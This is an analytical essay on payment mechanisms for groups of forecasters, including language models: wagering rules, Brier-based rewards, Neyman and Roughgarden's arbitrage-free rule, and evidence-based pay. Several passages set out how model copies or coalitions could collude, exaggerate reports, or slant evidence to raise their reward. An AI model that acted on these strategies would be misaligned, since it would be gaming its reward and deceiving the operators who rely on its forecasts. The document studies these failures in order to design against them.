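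The market's designers saw a similar gap when they tested it on nine models that forecast Belgian offshore wind power. A neural network using German weather data came eighth in total pay, even though it had the largest weight in the median forecast between July and August. Another model earned almost as much as the best-paid one, although its weights in the high and low forecasts were small for most of the year.

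A different option is to let forecasters choose their own weights. In Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, each language model states a probability and a wager w, and receives

w × (own score − the others' score − cw).

The constant c penalizes large wagers, and the operator uses the wagers as weights. Honest reporting is again a dominant strategy for any positive wager. The best wager is the model's expected advantage over the others divided by 2c, so a model that expects to beat the others by 0.10 should wager twice as much as one that expects to beat them by 0.05.

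Luo and colleagues tested this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each learned its wagers through a small network that took the model's internal activations as input, and the combined predictions were about as good as those of centrally trained methods. They kept the models themselves fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would keep the models' probabilities honest.

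Wagers reward a model for knowing which questions it is good at, which is a useful kind of diversity. But a model that expects to do worse than the others should wager nothing, even if its mistakes differ from theirs. In the example of two candidates, the existing group's average had an expected Brier score of 0.16. If the operator compared each candidate with that average, and neither candidate could tell which questions it was good at, both would wager nothing.

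### Collusion and copies

The honesty guarantees assume that forecasters act separately. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example of three forecasters who put the chance of rain at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Each receives one minus its Brier score.

| Reports | Total pay if it rains | Total pay if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.4, 0.5, 0.9) | 2.38 | 1.78 |
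| All report 0.6 | 2.52 | 1.92 |

The three forecasters together gain 0.14 by colluding, whatever the weather, and they can agree beforehand how to share it. This riskless profit is called *arbitrage*. Every strictly proper score allows it when forecasters disagree and the operator pays each of them separately.

The profit is three times the diversity of the honest reports, by the earlier decomposition. A plain average would still be 0.6, but the operator could no longer see that the forecasters disagreed, give them different weights or learn which is most accurate.

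Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that honesty maximizes a group's total expected weight under a proper score, which seems to contradict this. Their total adds up the weight each member expects for itself. By that measure, the three forecasters would lose 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09 by colluding, since each moves away from its own belief. But the forecaster who believes 0.4 also expects the other two to gain a combined 0.18, and it will agree to collude if they pass on enough of that gain.

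A fixed pot stops the group as a whole from profiting, but some members can still profit at the expense of the rest. If the same three forecasters collude in a group of five under the equal-stake formula above, they gain 1.4% of the pot whatever the outcome, and the other two lose that amount.

Copies of one model can collude easily, because a single developer collects all their pay. Copies that have found different evidence can agree on a number to report. A developer can also profit by entering identical copies. If five sellers are equally accurate, each receives 20% of the pot, but one who enters twice receives two of six shares, or 33%. The wind-power market was designed on the assumption that every seller has one identity and acts independently.

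Neyman and Roughgarden found a strictly proper rule that rules out arbitrage by a group of any size. With n forecasters, it pays each one

own score − (n − 1)² × score of the others' average + α × the probability that the others' average gave to what happened.

The score is quadratic and runs from −1 to 1, and α must be either negative or very large. Because of the first two terms, a coalition's total pay depends only on the average of its members' reports, so moving them all to that average earns nothing extra. The last term ensures that changing the average lowers the coalition's total pay for at least one outcome.

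One drawback is that a forecaster's reward depends mostly on the other forecasters. With five forecasters, the rule's second term multiplies the score of the others' average by 16. If the event happens, that term alone makes the forecaster's reward 2.88 lower when the others' average is 0.6 than when it is 0.5. The forecaster's own report can never change its reward by more than 2.

The rule also prevents only *riskless* profits. Suppose α is just below zero and there are three forecasters, two who believe the probability is 0.9 and a third who reports 0.5. If the two are honest, each expects a payment of −2.14. If both report 0, each expects −0.70. Reporting 0 ruins each one's own score, but it also ruins the benchmark that the rule compares the other with, and the rule multiplies the benchmark's score by four. Either would gain by breaking the agreement, so the two need to trust each other,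 unless they are copies with a common owner. Neyman and Roughgarden call this kind of profit "expected arbitrage" and discuss protection against it as a subject for future work.

### Mixing the two rewards

An operator could also combine an accuracy reward with some pay for contribution. Suppose the accuracy reward has weight 1 − λ and the leave-one-out reward has weight λ, both use the Brier score, and the group forecast q is a plain average of n reports. The forecaster then wants to minimize the expected value of

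(1 − λ)(r − y)² + λ(q − y)².

As before, p is its belief, r its report, y the outcome and m the average it expects from the others. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

(1 − λ)(r − p) + (λ/n) × [(r + (n − 1)m)/n − p] = 0.

Multiplying by n² and collecting the terms in r − p gives

(1 − λ)n²(r − p) + λ[(r − p) − (n − 1)(p − m)] = 0,

and therefore

r − p = λ(n − 1)(p − m) / [(1 − λ)n² + λ].

With five forecasters, p = 0.6, m = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the best report is about 0.615, compared with 1.0 under the leave-one-out reward alone. The exaggeration is small because changing one report moves the average by only a fifth of that change, while the full change affects the forecaster's accuracy score.

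This also makes the contribution rewards small, so a developer may be tempted to scale them up. Multiplying them by n raises the best report to 0.667, and multiplying them by n² raises it to 0.800. Training code that rescales each reward to vary by a similar amount before adding them could unintentionally have such an effect. Readers can therefore infer little about honesty from the description "50% contribution reward" unless the developer also states the scale.

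The two candidates from earlier show how much exaggeration a useful mixture might involve. The accuracy reward favours the first candidate by 0.03, and the leave-one-out reward favours the second by 0.00456. For the second, more useful candidate to get the larger total reward, the leave-one-out reward needs about 6.6 times the weight of the accuracy reward, or a λ of about 0.87 without rescaling. At that weight, a forecaster who believes 0.6 and expects the others to report 0.5 does best to report 0.683. A smaller weight would keep reports closer to beliefs but still give the less useful candidate the larger reward.

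Raja, Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, propose a two-part payment to sellers when a client already has a forecast and wants a better one. One part redistributes the sellers' wagers according to their relative scores. The other divides the value of the improvement among sellers who scored better than the client, in proportion to each seller's score multiplied by its wager. The rule is only "conditionally truthful", meaning that sellers should be honest if they lack the information or influence to manipulate it.

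Paying sellers for improving on the client's forecast can give them a reason to misreport. Suppose the client's forecast is 0.5, another seller reports 0.7, and both sellers have wagered the same amount. A seller that also believes 0.5 can't beat the client with an honest report, so it gets none of the improvement payment. If it reports 0.51 and the event happens, it scores slightly better than the client and collects about 45% of that payment, which is meant to reward contribution, despite adding almost nothing to the forecast. Reporting 0.51 instead of 0.5 lowers its expected Brier-based score by only 0.0001.

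### Paying for evidence instead of the number

An operator could instead reward a forecaster for the evidence it finds, separately from the forecast it reports. This design extends the earlier results, and there appears to be no published test of it.

Each forecaster first submits the documents and notes it has found. It then states a probability, and the operator gives it a reward based only on that probability's accuracy. A separate model, the reader, makes one forecast from everyone's evidence and another without this forecaster's evidence. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster also receives an evidence reward, equal to the reader's score with its evidence minus the reader's score without it. The evidence reward doesn't depend on the stated probability, so exaggerating that probability can't increase it. With five forecasters, the reader makes six forecasts per question, or 32 if the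 operator wants exact Shapley rewards so that forecasters who find the same document share the credit.

Forecasters may then be tempted to slant their evidence instead of exaggerating their number. If the reader reacts too weakly to evidence, a forecaster can gain by leaving out documents that count against its view. As in Conitzer's mechanism, full disclosure is an equilibrium if the reader weighs all the evidence correctly, but a language model won't always do so. The operator could check for slanted selections by having another model search the same sources, at extra cost.

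The operator can use past reports to learn a rule for combining the stated probabilities, which lets the group forecast benefit from diversity without any change in pay. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) finds that a model's learned weight depends on how much its errors differ from the other models' errors, not on how well it performs alone. Some weak models receive negative weights, so the rule subtracts part of their forecasts from the total.

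Such a rule works best with an accuracy reward. Under a leave-one-out reward, a forecaster with weight w exaggerates by a factor of 1/w, so one with a negative weight does best by moving its report in the wrong direction. For example, a forecaster with a weight of −0.2 that believes the probability is 0.6 and expects the others' weighted average to be 0.5 does best by reporting 0, even though it thinks the event is more likely than the others do. Weights learned from honest reports would also no longer be right once the reports changed. A rule that combined the evidence correctly, as Bayesian aggregation does, would avoid both problems, but it requires far more knowledge than past forecasts usually provide.

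### The designs compared

The table also includes the earlier proposal to give each copy of a model one move in a market scoring rule, with the models in random order.

| Design | Is honesty best? | Does it pay for diversity? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pay, with contribution used only for weights | Yes, if future weight has no value to the forecaster | No, but the operator can select for it | Forecasters may compete for weight |
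| Equal-stake relative score | Yes | No | Copies and coalitions can profit |
| Relative score with wagers | Yes | Only for knowing where one does better | Leaves out weak models whose errors would offset others' |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's rule | Yes, for anyone acting alone | No | Pay depends mostly on others, and partners can gain by sabotage |
| Accuracy and leave-one-out mixed | Only approximately | Partly | Exaggeration depends on the scale of each reward |
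| Accuracy pay plus separate pay for evidence | Yes, for the stated probability | Yes | Forecasters may slant their evidence, and the design is untested |
| Market scoring rule, one move per copy | Yes, if each copy receives only its own payment | Yes, for information that improves the current forecast | Needs many queries |
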